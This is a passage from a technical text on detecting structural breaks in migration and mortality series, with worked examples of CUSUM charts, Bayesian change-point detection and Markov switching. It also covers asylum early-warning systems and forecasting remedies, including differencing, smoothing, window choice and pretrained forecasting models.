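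Van Berkum and colleagues used the Bai-Perron method on Dutch and Belgian mortality in January 2014, and O'Hare and Li used it on mortality in four countries in a paper dated October 2014. Seven years later, Miladinov wrote that, to the best of the author's knowledge, no earlier study had applied the method to demographic time series. Those two had, though Miladinov's may still be the first to apply it to a country's population growth rate.

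## Detecting a break as the data arrive

Tests on completed series need several years of data on each side of a break, but a forecaster working in real time may have only one or two unusual figures.

### The cost of waiting

Take again the ten-year net migration series, which began with 120, 80, 110, 90 and 100 (in thousands), and suppose that the sixth figure, 60, has just arrived. The first five figures have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.8. A prediction test divides the gap between the new figure and the mean by the error to expect when predicting one value from five earlier ones:

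t = (60 − 100) / (15.8 · √(1 + 1/5)) = −2.31

With 4 degrees of freedom, t must be beyond ±2.78 to be significant at the 5% level, so the forecaster raises no alarm. A stable series would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

The following year's figure is 20. A joint test now asks whether both new figures fit the old mean. The squared distances from a single mean add up to 1,000 for the first five years and 6,943 for all seven:

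F = [(6,943 − 1,000) / 2] / [1,000 / 4] = 11.9

This exceeds the 5% threshold of 6.94, so the forecaster detects the break one year after the first low figure. If the agency publishes each figure six months after the year ends, that detection comes two and a half years after migration fell.

A forecaster who tests only for falls can use a threshold of −2.13 and would raise the alarm after the first low figure. In a stable series, this threshold doubles the rate of false alarms about falls from one every 40 years to one every 20.

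*Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) applied a sequence of similar tests to the UK money supply after a 1984 law let banks pay interest on current accounts. The evidence against the old model grew stronger as more quarterly data arrived.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from the mean, so that several moderately low figures can raise an alarm even if no single one would. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for monitoring production lines. To watch for a fall in migration, an analyst takes these steps:

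1. Estimate the normal mean μ and standard deviation σ from a calibration period.
2. Calculate how many standard deviations each new figure lies below the mean, and subtract an allowance k for ordinary variation.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

In symbols, the running total is

V(t) = max(0, V(t−1) + (μ − x(t))/σ − k)

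A second chart with the sign reversed watches for rises. Napierała, Hilton and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an Early Warning System for Monitoring Asylum-Related Migration Flows in Europe*, used a k of 1 and an h of 2.5. With k at 1, the migration series gives:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net migration, in thousands | 120 | 80 | 110 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
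| Running total V | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 5.59 |

The total passes 2.5 in year 7, when the joint test also detects the break. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm would come a year earlier.

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. Napierała and colleagues simulated a million stable series with their settings. The median wait for a false alarm was 498 observations, or about 41 years of monthly data, but 5% of the series produced one within about 39. The table compares the two thresholds when the mean drops by 1.6 standard deviations, as in the earlier example of a region whose net migration falls from 20,000 to 12,000. Every figure in it except the 498 is an approximate calculation.

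| Threshold h | Median wait for a false alarm | Average number of new figures needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65 figures | 3 |
| 2.5 | 498 figures | 5 |

These rates assume that the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation and that the errors are independent. Five calibration years are far too few to guarantee the rates, and autocorrelation causes false alarms here as it does in tests on completed series. Charting a model's forecast errors instead of the raw figures reduces these false alarms.

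Monitoring more series also produces more false alarms. An agency that monitors 27 independent monthly series at the stricter threshold should expect a false alarm in one of them within about a year and a half. False alarms are more frequent, too, when data arrive more often. Napierała and colleagues point out that a one-in-100 false alarm rate means one every two years in weekly data, but one every four days in hourly data.

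For a shift of known size, a suitably tuned CUSUM chart has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same false alarm rate, but simpler methods can come close. Napierała and colleagues compared CUSUM with a moving average that gives recent figures more weight, using ten series of asylum applications or border detections. The two methods gave alarms in the same month for eight of the series.

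### Bayesian online change-point detection

A CUSUM chart either raises an alarm or doesn't. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. Each new figure requires these steps:

1. For every possible run length, use only the data from that run to calculate how probable the new figure was.
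2. Multiply by the run's previous probability and by 1 − H, where H is the chance that a new regime starts in any given period. This gives the weight for the run continuing.
3. Calculate how probable the figure would be as the start of a new regime, and multiply by H.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Forecast the next figure from each run, and average the forecasts using these probabilities.

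If regimes last λ periods on average, H is 1/λ. The table shows the method's results for the migration series with two values of λ. The calculations assume that the standard deviation within each regime is known to be 15.8 and that the mean of a new regime comes from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 50. The last row shows the results if the second low figure had been 60 instead of 20.

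| Figures after the first five years | Probability that a new regime began in year 6 or later, λ = 20 years | Same, λ = 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 3% |
| 60, 20 | 98% | 97% |
| 60, 60 | 46% | 16% |

The choice of λ hardly matters for the very low figure of 20, but it matters a great deal for a milder drop. A forecaster who expects frequent breaks will detect small ones sooner but also mistake more random variation for breaks.

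The forecast changes before anyone declares a break. With λ at 20, the forecast for the next year is 89 after the first low figure and 42 after the second. The forecast usually becomes more uncertain just after a break, because the new run contains little data.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on well-drilling measurements, daily share returns, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. The drops in run length closely matched the abrupt changes in the well data. The method assumes that observations within a regime are independent, so persistent migration or mortality data need a model that allows for autocorrelation.

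### Markov-switching models

In a Markov-switching model, the series moves between a fixed number of regimes, and the chance of moving depends only on the current one. It is a type of hidden Markov model, so called because the analyst doesn't observe the regime and has to infer it from the data:

1. Choose the number of regimes, and estimate the mean and variance of each and the probabilities of moving between them.
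2. Before each new figure, use those probabilities to update the chance of being in each regime.
3. When the figure arrives, multiply each chance by the probability of that figure in that regime, and rescale so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose migration has a high regime with a mean of 100 and a low one with a mean of 40, both with a standard deviation of 15.8. A figure of 60 is 11 times as likely in the low regime as in the high one. If the forecaster was sure last year that migration was in the high regime, and the chance of a switch is 5% a year, that figure raises the probability of the low regime to 37%. A further figure of 20 makes the low regime almost certain.

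The forecaster raises an alarm when the probability of the low regime passes 50%:

| Yearly chance of a switch | Probability of the low regime after a figure of 60 | False alarms in the high regime | Chance of missing the low regime in its first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | one in 150 years | 9% |
| 5% | 37% | one in 270 years | 13% |
| 1% | 10% | one in 1,060 years | 25% |

These error rates are low because the forecaster specified the new mean in advance. If migration rose to 160 instead, the model would assign it to the high regime with near certainty and give no alarm. If it fell to −50, the model would assign it to the low regime and keep forecasting a recovery towards 40. A switching model can only assign data to regimes that the forecaster has built in or estimated from past data.

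A model whose regimes can recur is better suited to wars than to medical advances with lasting effects. For French civilian men from 1925 to 2020, *Applying Markov-switching Bayesian vector autoregression to an age-partitioned Lee–Carter mortality model* (Droms, Brewer and Smith, 2025) therefore combines temporary switches with one permanent change in slope per age group. The permanent changes came in 1955 for ages 0–14, 1999 for ages 15–49, 1978 for ages 50–86 and 1962 for ages 87–95. The temporary regime changes came in 1940 and 1951 for all ages.

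The switching model's mean squared error in forecasts of 1 to 20 years was 22% of the original Lee-Carter model's. But much of the improvement came from fitting the age groups separately, since versions without switching also easily beat Lee-Carter.

### Two regimes in Russian mortality

In *A Beta-GAM Hidden Markov Model for Proportion Time Series*, Nigri, Shang and Bonetti (2026) fitted a hidden Markov model to the female share of deaths in Russia at each age from 0 to 40 in each year from 1960 to 2014. Within each regime, the expected share follows a smooth curve by age that dips between about 15 and 35, when many more men than women die from accidents, violence and alcohol.

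The researchers tried two to five regimes, but only the two-regime version passed their checks. One regime, with a deeper dip and more variable shares, was common in the early 1960s and returned briefly in the early 2010s. The other dominated from the late 1960s onwards.

The model shows no separate regime for the early 1990s, when Russian mortality rose sharply. A ratio can miss such a crisis if deaths rise by a similar proportion among men and women. The researchers still consider the regimes consistent with Russia's mortality history, but they warn against treating the switches as precisely dated breaks.

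The estimated chances of staying in each regime from one observation to the next are 96.2% and 99.1%. If the data run through all 41 ages before moving to the next year, the chances of going a full year without a switch are about 20% and 69%.

The fit is also little help in judging how soon anyone could have detected the change in the 1960s. The method chose the most likely sequence of regimes using the whole record, so data up to 2014 helped classify 1968. In simulations with four regimes, it classified 93% of observations correctly. This fell to 81% when the record was shorter and regimes lasted about 7 observations instead of 20. In both tests the researchers gave the model the correct number of regimes.

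### Faster indicators

Monthly data, such as the records the U.S. Census Bureau used for its early 2026 projections, can shorten the delay, but each monthly figure is noisier relative to the change. In the migration series, the annual mean falls by 60,000, or 3.8 standard deviations. The monthly mean falls by 5,000, which is 1.1 standard deviations if monthly errors are independent. A CUSUM chart tuned to give one false alarm in about 60 years would detect the fall after about nine months on average, compared with 24 months for the annual joint test.

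Publication delays reduce this advantage. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) reports that border data from Frontex, the EU border agency, usually arrive two to three months late. A forecast for the next 12 months may therefore have to extend 15 months beyond the latest data. Castle and colleagues note that measurement error in fast data can offset part of the gain from earlier detection.

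Each indicator captures a different stage of migration:

| Indicator | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internet searches | Before departure | Many people who search never move |
| Visas issued | Before arrival | They leave out people who need no visa or enter illegally |
| Border detections | At arrival | They miss undetected crossings and count repeat crossings |
| Asylum applications and other registrations | Usually after arrival | They depend on how fast officials can process cases |
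| Household surveys | After arrival | Small samples and non-response |

Asylum applications can stop tracking arrivals when registration offices are at capacity. Greek officials registered about 4,000 applications a month in the first half of 2016, but a special exercise that June found another 15,500 asylum seekers in its first month. Public holidays have a smaller effect. In Italy, weekly applications dropped during holidays and rebounded the next week. The drop and the rebound could each trigger a false alarm.

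The calibration period also matters. Weekly Greek data began only in October 2015, when arrivals were already high, so a CUSUM chart based on them gave no alarm until February 2016. A chart based on monthly applications and calibrated on 2008–2013 gave an alarm in January 2015, and one based on border detections on the Eastern Mediterranean route gave an alarm a few months earlier.

Border data were not always faster. For four nationalities across the EU, Napierała and colleagues' CUSUM charts gave these first alarms:

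| Nationality | Asylum applications | Border detections |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan | January 2014 | December 2014 |
| Syrian | February 2014 | May 2014 |
| Nigerian | May 2014 | July 2014 |
| Iraqi | July 2014 | March 2015 |

Some asylum applicants were already living in the EU and applied again when conditions at home worsened, and others entered legally. Border data were useless for Venezuelans, who mostly don't need a visa, because officials detected only eight crossing illegally from 2009 to 2019. Application data triggered an alarm in May 2015.

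The Syrian alarm came 20 months before asylum applications peaked in October 2015. That much warning would have been useful to planners, but the alarm showed only that applications had risen above normal, not how high they would go.

### What early-warning systems have achieved

The EU Asylum Agency (EUAA) collects data from member countries through an Early warning and Preparedness System, which it describes in *An innovative framework analysing asylum related migration* (2023). It also surveys asylum seekers and is developing an index of conditions that drive people to leave, according to its *Data Analysis and Research*. *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2020) combines reports of events in countries of origin, internet searches, border detections and asylum recognition rates to forecast applications up to four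 weeks ahead.

Barker and Bijak (2023), in *Could we have seen it coming?*, tried to extend the warning to six months. They defined a crisis month by the level and growth of asylum applications, then related it to trade, exchange rates, news reports and internet searches from six months earlier. The table shows their Syrian model with the highest accuracy and the Ukrainian model that missed the fewest crisis months:

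| | Syria | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis months with a warning | 64 | 33 |
| Crisis months without a warning | 0 | 3 |
| Calm months with a false alarm | 5 of 91 | 23 of 121 |
| Share of warnings that were false | 7% | 41% |

These figures overstate what the models could have done at the time. Barker and Bijak report no test on months left out of the fitting, and they chose the variables and alarm thresholds using the same record. The figures also count months rather than separate crises, and most of the 64 Syrian months belong to one long crisis that began in 2011.

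The Ukrainian model gave warnings for February and March 2022, using data from August and September 2021. The models that used current data gave no warning for February, and Barker and Bijak attribute this to a poorer choice of variables. It is odd for older data to work better, and with so many candidate variables, the success with six-month-old data may be partly luck.

The alarm threshold again controls the balance between false alarms and missed crises. The Ukrainian model raised an alarm when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 19%, a threshold chosen to classify as many months correctly as possible. A threshold of 90% would have minimised false alarms relative to correct ones but missed more crisis months.

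Bosco and colleagues combined a neural network with expert judgement to forecast a range for illegal border crossings over the next 12 months. They tested it on 32 overlapping periods between 2021 and 2024:

| Route | Periods in which the outcome fell within the range |
|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 of 32 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 of 32 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 of 32 |
| West African | 20 of 32 |
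| Western Balkan | 19 of 32 |

The researchers calculated the test's "expert" input from the actual outcomes, averaged over six months, rather than using real expert judgements. The results therefore show how well the method works when experts correctly judge whether crossings will be low, medium or high, which is the hardest part of the forecast.

Forecasts for the West African route had the same problem as those from a switching model with too few regimes. Crossings there had risen since 2020 to as much as 100 times their earlier level, so even the highest category in the training data produced forecasts that were too low. An analyst can enter a higher value to represent a lasting change in level, but must first recognise that the change has happened.

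### Detecting a break and predicting one

A warning about asylum applications can come months ahead and still only detect a break in migration that has already begun, because people may have left home or crossed a border without yet appearing in the final count. Predicting a break means forecasting the change in migration before any such movement starts. Castle and colleagues judged in 2008 that existing methods generally could not forecast the timing, form and size of location shifts, and Napierała and colleagues stress that their early-warning models do not predict migration.

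Breaks are harder to predict because they are rare. Suppose a new crisis begins in one month out of 100, and a system has the same hit and false alarm rates as the Ukrainian model, 92% and 19%. In 10,000 months, it would warn of 92 of the 100 new crises but also give about 1,880 false alarms, so more than 95% of its warnings would be false.

Planners can prepare for surges without predicting when they will happen. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) forecasts a full range of possible monthly applications for each EU country. Its models start from the latest level and let the size of random changes vary over time. In 100 rolling tests per country, applications exceeded the 95th percentile of the one-month forecast about 5% of the time, as they should. For the six-month forecast, the share was only 3%, so those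 ranges were somewhat too wide.

The best model for each country reduced errors in forecasting unusually high numbers by about a quarter compared with a simpler random walk. This probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers picked the best of 57 models for each country after seeing the results.

A planner can also act before the data establish that a break has occurred. If extra reception places cost €1 million and would save €10 million in a surge, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a surge exceeds 10%. A 15% probability that a surge has begun, based on one unusual figure, would already justify the spending.

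## Forecasting after a break and allowing for the next one

Most remedies for a suspected break give the newest data more weight. This removes some of the bias left over from the old regime, but it also makes the forecast more sensitive to random error in the latest data. Econometricians call forecasts that accept this trade-off robust.

### The cause of the break decides the remedy

Suppose a population, measured in thousands above some base, has grown by 10 a year and reached 200. The next count should be 210, but a census shows the old counts were 50 too high, so the agency publishes 160. Growth is still 10 a year, so the following count will be 170.

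A forecaster who repeats the last change, a fall of 40, predicts 120. Adding the old slope to the new level gives 170, which is right. Ignoring the new count and extending the old line gives 220.

The same count of 160 could also result from a processing error that the agency corrects a year later, or from people starting to leave at a rate of 40 a year. The table shows each forecast minus the actual value.

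| Why the count fell to 160 | Next count | Extend the old line (220) | New level plus old slope (170) | Repeat the last change (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing error, later put right | 220 | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| Corrected count | 170 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Lasting change of slope | 120 | +100 | +50 | 0 |

Each method is exactly right for one cause and wrong for the other two. The data up to 160 are identical in all three cases, so the forecaster needs outside information, such as the agency's method notes, to determine which row applies.

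The error grows with the forecast horizon. After the corrected count, a forecaster who repeats the fall of 40 for five years ends up 250 too low. Waiting a year would have prevented this, because the last change would then have been +10.

The cause of the break also affects which slope to use. If the overcount of 50 built up evenly over ten years, true growth was only 5 a year, and the next count will be 165.

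### Intercept correction

In an intercept correction, the forecaster adds the model's latest error to its forecasts. In the earlier example of an AR(1) for net migration with a φ of 0.8, the mean fell from 1 million to 0. Migration has settled at 0, but the model still forecasts 200,000 for next year, as it did for last year. Last year's error was therefore −200,000, and adding it gives the right forecast of 0.

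To forecast further ahead, the forecaster has to apply the correction in every year of the calculation. The uncorrected forecast for five years ahead is 672,000. Subtracting 200,000 once gives 472,000, whereas subtracting 200,000 at each yearly step keeps the forecast at 0 throughout.

The latest error also contains that year's random variation, so the correction adds that variation to the new forecast. Suppose net migration has varied independently from year to year around a known mean of 20,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the mean hasn't changed, the correction raises the typical forecast error from 5,000 to about 7,100. If the mean has fallen to 12,000, the correction lowers the typical error from about 9,400 to 7,100. The correction reduces the typical error only when the mean has shifted by more than one standard deviation.

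Averaging the last three errors adds less noise, so the typical error is about 5,800 if no shift has occurred. But one year after a shift, the average includes only a third of the shift.

### Differencing

A forecaster can also remove the old mean from the model altogether. Subtracting last year's AR(1) equation from this year's cancels the mean and leaves

forecast = M(T) + φ·(M(T) − M(T−1))

where M(T) is the latest net migration. Suppose migration is on its way from 1 million to 0 and the last three figures, in thousands, are 1,000, 800 and 640. The old AR(1) forecasts a recovery to 712. The differenced version forecasts 640 − 0.8·160 = 512, which is the next value on the expected path. Continuing the calculation brings the forecast down to 0, although nobody has told the model what the new mean is.

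This accuracy depends on clean data. If the latest figure is 50 too high, the error enters both the level and the change, so next year's forecast is 90 too high and the long-run forecast is 250 too high. Such errors are common when a forecaster most wants to rely on the latest figure, because the newest population estimates are partly projections.

Forecasting that a population will repeat its last change takes differencing a step further and needs no estimated coefficients. Clements and Hendry explain that this crude rule can beat a careful model after a break because the latest change already reflects the new parameters and every influence the model leaves out. The forecaster doesn't have to identify any of them. The rule also carries forward the latest random error, which doubles that error's contribution to the variance of the forecast. Clements and Hendry add that the rule follows events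 after they happen rather than really forecasting them.

Castle and colleagues used simulations to measure the size of this trade-off. They generated series of 45 observations from an AR(1) with a φ of 0.9 and random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The intercept was 5 through observation 30, then fell, and returned to 5 after observation 40. The table compares the typical errors of one-step forecasts from an ordinary AR(1) and from its differenced version.

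| Fall in the intercept | Ordinary AR(1) | Differenced AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.38 |

Differencing raises forecast error by 28% when there has been no break and lowers it by 36% after the largest break. Its error hardly depends on the size of the break, which helps a forecaster who doesn't know that size.

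### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing updates an estimated level by a fixed share of each new forecast error. If the share is 0.3, the estimate moves 30% of the way to each year's count. Five years after a shift in the mean, 17% of the original bias remains, compared with 91% for an average that includes 50 years of older data. A share of 0.8 leaves 4% after two years, but the estimate follows random variation much more closely.

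A version for trending series also updates a slope. This lets it follow a reversal, but it also means that a correction to the counts can distort the slope. In the example above, the forecaster expected 210 and saw 160. If the method assigns half of the error to the level and half of that adjustment to the slope, the estimated slope drops from +10 to −2.5. The forecast for the next year is 182.5, and the method now projects a decline, although growth never changed.

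Damping the trend limits the damage from a wrong slope. The forecaster multiplies the slope by a factor below 1 for each further year, so that

forecast for year h = level + (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^h)·slope

with a factor of 0.8. Take the population that rose to 200 and has now fallen by 10 a year to 150. Without damping, the five-year forecast is 100. With damping it is 123, and the forecast never drops below 110 however far ahead it goes.

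If the fall continues, the damped forecast is 23 too high after five years and the undamped one is right. If the population stabilises at 150, the damped forecast is 27 too low and the undamped one is 50 too low. Damping is a compromise between continuing the latest trend and forecasting no change. It suits a forecaster who believes a new trend is real but doubts that it will last.

### How much old data to keep

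Shortening the estimation window removes observations from before the break. The new estimate has less bias but more variance, because it uses fewer years of data.

For a shift in the mean, the forecaster can calculate the best compromise. Let k be the number of years since the break, δ the size of the shift and σ the standard deviation of the yearly errors. If older years make up a share w of the window, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

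(w·δ)² + (1 − w)·σ²/k

The first term is the squared bias from the older years, and the second is the variance. The sum is smallest when

w = σ² / (2·k·δ²)

or when the window includes the whole record, if this formula gives 1 or more. Older data are thus worth keeping when the shift is small, the series is noisy or the break is very recent.

The table shows the resulting typical error in the estimated mean for net migration with a σ of 5,000, three years after a break that followed 50 stable years.

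| Size of the shift | Three new years only | Three new years and one old | All 53 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,890 | 2,550 | 2,010 |
| 4,000 | 2,890 | 2,690 | 3,840 |
| 8,000 | 2,890 | 3,200 | 7,580 |

Ignoring the break and using the whole record gives the best forecast after a shift of 2,000, but after a shift of 8,000, including even one year from before the break makes the forecast worse.

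In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the shift from the same three years. That estimate has a standard error of about 3,000, so the forecaster can't reliably tell which row of the table applies. The date of the break may be uncertain too.

Discarding data increases the standard error of a slope more than that of a mean. In the series that rose for 20 years and fell for five, a line through all 26 counts has a slope of +7.7, while a line through the last six has the correct slope of −10. If each count had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the slope would be 0.26 with the full record and 2.4 with six counts, about nine times as large. The short window is clearly better here because the slope changed by 20, but it would be a poor choice if the slope had changed by only 1 or 2.

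### Averaging forecasts

A forecaster who can't tell which remedy fits may average the forecasts from several. The three forecasts after the count of 160 average 170. This average misses the outcome by at most 50 in any row of that table, whereas extending the old line or repeating the last change can miss by 100.

Forecasters can also average the forecasts from several estimation windows instead of choosing one. For the region whose mean migration fell from 20,000 to 12,000 three years ago, windows of 3, 10 and 53 years would give forecasts of about 12,000, 17,600 and 19,500. Their average, about 16,400, is well above the new mean, but it would be less wrong than the 3-year forecast if the three low years were chance. Clements and Hendry cite several studies in which combining estimation windows improved forecasts of unstable economic series.

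Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) point out in *Foundation or Formula* that the average absolute error of a combined forecast can never exceed the average of its members' errors. It can still exceed the error of the best member. On simulated data, their combination of three standard statistical methods did worse than an automatic ARIMA model because one member sometimes failed badly. On 1,000 real monthly series, the same combination had a slightly smaller error than any of its members.

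Averaging projections helps when their errors partly cancel. If one projection of births is 40,000 too high and another is 20,000 too low, their average is only 10,000 too high. Clements and Hendry warn that averaging fails when a break affects every model in the same way. If migration falls permanently, ten projections that assume it will return to its old level will all be too high, and so will their average. Clements and Hendry also caution against averaging every available model, because many poor models can outweigh the few good ones.

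### Why the model that described 2020 best forecast badly

Castle and colleagues found that a plain AR(1) model predicted UK output in 2021 and early 2022 far better than a version with three pulses and four steps that closely described the pandemic. As noted earlier, unmodelled breaks tend to push estimated persistence towards 1, which is part of their explanation. But the estimate here was only 0.80, so this can't fully explain the result.

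The plain model's coefficients also imply a long-run level of output only about 6% below that in the researchers' final model, so its forecasts moved toward roughly normal output.

The detailed model had a much weaker basis for its long-run level. Its last step ended in October 2020 and December had its own pulse, so only November determined the intercept for 2021. The steps fitted past output closely because they gave the model a new mean every few months, but the last of those means predicted the recovery poorly. Castle and colleagues also note that the forecasts started from a slight downturn just before output rose strongly.

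The researchers first let the persistence of output change at every step, which had worked well in their simulations but did not correct the forecasts. Dropping all the steps and keeping pulses only for March and April 2020, with or without one for May, did correct them. This treats the lockdown as a large temporary shock that did not change the economy's long-run level.

The researchers chose those months using a separate analysis of quarterly output, after seeing the first model fail. They conclude that modelling often requires judgement. A forecaster in January 2021 would have needed to judge that output would recover, which the monthly figures alone could not establish.

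Two other UK series they studied gave mixed results. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of forecasts made with data up to 2009.

| Model | Wage growth, 2010–2018 | Unemployment rate, after 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| Steps | 3.36 | 0.65 |
| Steps and changes in other coefficients | 2.59 | 0.40 |
| AR(1) | 1.68 | |
| Automatic average of three simple methods | 1.25 | |

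For unemployment, letting the persistence change in 1974 reduced the error by more than a third. For wages, every attempt to model past breaks made the forecasts worse, and the average of three simple methods did best, though its intervals were wider. One of the three methods dampens recent growth and another halves the trend, so the average never fully extends the latest trend.

### Giving the next break a probability

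All these remedies respond to a break that has already happened. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, stress that no method is robust to an unforeseen break that comes after the forecast. Forecasters can still allow for such a break in the uncertainty they state.

Suppose a region's annual net migration has a mean of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000. Each year there is also a 5% chance that the mean shifts permanently, by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10,000. Allowing for these shifts leaves the central forecast unchanged but widens the 95% interval for total migration over ten years from about ±31,000 to about ±110,000. The probability that no shift occurs in those ten years is 60%, so most outcomes will lie near the centre of this wide range.

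The interval's width depends heavily on the assumed chance of a break. At 2% a year, the interval is only about ±65,000. A Bayesian forecaster combines a prior estimate of this chance with the record. A prior equivalent to one break in 20 years starts at 5%. If the record shows one break in 70 years, the new estimate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. A prior equivalent to five breaks in 100 years also starts at 5%, but the same record lowers it only to 3.5%. Breaks in similar countries can supply a better prior than one country's history, provided the forecaster believes those countries face similar risks.

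Such intervals are difficult to check. Seventy years of annual data contain only seven separate ten-year periods, and correct 95% intervals would contain all seven outcomes about 70% of the time. Even if all seven outcomes fell inside their intervals, that would therefore be weak evidence for the assumed probability.

A model can instead let the size of ordinary shocks vary over time. *A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework* (Fung, Peters and Shevchenko, 2016) did this for the mortality index of Danish men, using a Bayesian version of the Lee-Carter model over a period that included wars and epidemics as well as calm decades. The change markedly improved the fit, and it lets prediction intervals widen after turbulent years and narrow after quiet ones. But the model gives no probability to a lasting change in the drift, the kind of change that made so many mortality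 forecasts too pessimistic.

### Policy scenarios

Some breaks have a cause that is known before they appear in the data, such as an announced change in visa rules. Hendry and Mizon propose starting from a robust statistical forecast, which adapts to past breaks, and adding the new policy's effect as estimated by a model that includes the policy. The addition is needed because the statistical forecast contains no information about the new rules. The policy model may have the wrong level of migration but still describe how migration responds to such rules.

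Suppose a forecast based on the latest data puts net migration next year at 300,000, and a model of visa applications implies that a new rule will reduce it by 80,000. The combined forecast is 220,000. If the rule actually reduces migration by 50,000, to 250,000, the combined forecast is off by 30,000, while a forecast that ignored the rule is off by 50,000. An estimated effect improves the forecast as long as it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect.

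The forecaster also has to avoid counting the policy's effect twice. If the rule took effect in July and the latest annual figure runs to December, the forecast's starting point already includes half a year of that effect. Hendry and Mizon illustrate their approach with models of UK consumer spending, not population data.

When policy is uncertain, separate scenarios are clearer than one adjusted forecast. The Congressional Budget Office's January 2025 projection was in effect one such scenario, because it assumed that existing laws and policies would continue. It would have been more useful to readers alongside a second projection that assumed tighter border rules. A scenario is most useful when the forecaster ties it to an observable event, such as the repeal of a law, so that readers know when to switch scenarios.

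### What expert judgement adds

Experts can supply information that a short record lacks, such as whether a low count reflects a new definition or how long a government is likely to keep a policy. Their numerical forecasts have been less reliable. For US migration in 2025, the agencies' detailed projections missed by about as much as a simple AR(1) model.

Expert ranges can also be too narrow. In the tests of EU border-crossing forecasts described earlier, the outcome fell within the range in 119 of 160 cases (74%). The researchers had calculated the "expert" input from the actual outcomes, so real experts would probably have done worse.

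It therefore makes sense to ask experts for the probability of each cause and use a formula to turn their answers into a forecast. For the count of 160, suppose an expert who has read the agency's notes puts the chance of a corrected count at 80% and of each other cause at 10%. The forecaster would publish 170 as the most likely figure, with a 10% chance each of 120 and 220. Stating probabilities also lets forecasters check the expert's judgement later, since causes judged 80% likely should prove correct about 80% of the time.

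### Machine-learning forecasts under breaks

Researchers have recently tested neural networks that learn from a large collection of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. These pretrained models might help after a break, because their training data include many series that change level or direction.

The most relevant demographic test is by Petnehazi, Gall and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates*. They forecast death rates at 111 ages using 50 national data files and compared the last five years of each record with the forecasts:

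| Method | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| Random forest trained on mortality data | 7.7 |
| Chronos (pretrained, 46 million parameters) | 7.8 |
| TimesFM (pretrained, from Google) | 11.4 |
| ARIMA | 11.4 |
| Lee-Carter | 14.1 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and this one was trained on all the countries together. Some of its training years may have overlapped with other countries' test years, which could have helped it slightly. Chronos did almost as well without this possible advantage.

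The comparison is less fair to the Lee-Carter model. It did especially badly in countries with long records, such as Sweden, where they go back to 1751. A drift averaged over centuries predicts the next five years poorly, so fitting the model to a shorter period might have closed much of the gap.

Many of the records end between 2020 and 2023, so the test years include the pandemic. But the test wasn't designed around breaks, and its results are grouped by age, national income and length of record, so they don't show which method recovered best when mortality changed course.

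Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series with a break, a jump in level of ten times the standard deviation of the noise. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, forecast the next 12 values of these series slightly better than the standard statistical methods. Its 80% intervals contained 83–89% of outcomes. The other methods' intervals contained 97–100% and were about twice as wide, because the jump had inflated those methods' estimates of ordinary variation.

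That result applies to a jump in level with some data after it. The break came 70% of the way through each series, leaving about seven observations after it in the shortest series and 60 in the longest. A demographer with only one or two annual figures since a border closure faces a harder problem. The test also didn't include sudden changes of slope, which is what a lasting fall in migration produces in a population count.

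Another of their simulations more closely resembles a population that stops growing. The series rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 200. When the forecasts began after growth had flattened, TimesFM-3 predicted a decline to 128 over the next 48 steps, and two other pretrained models also wrongly predicted a decline. Repeating past values gave far smaller errors. The researchers could not establish why the models predicted a decline.

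On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the standard methods. Its average error was somewhat higher than that of automatic ARIMA (0.61 against 0.54 on a common scale). A few series accounted for the difference, including short-term interest rates, where the model predicted that the 2024 cuts would continue much further than they did. A forecaster who assumes the last change will repeat makes the same mistake after a temporary fall.
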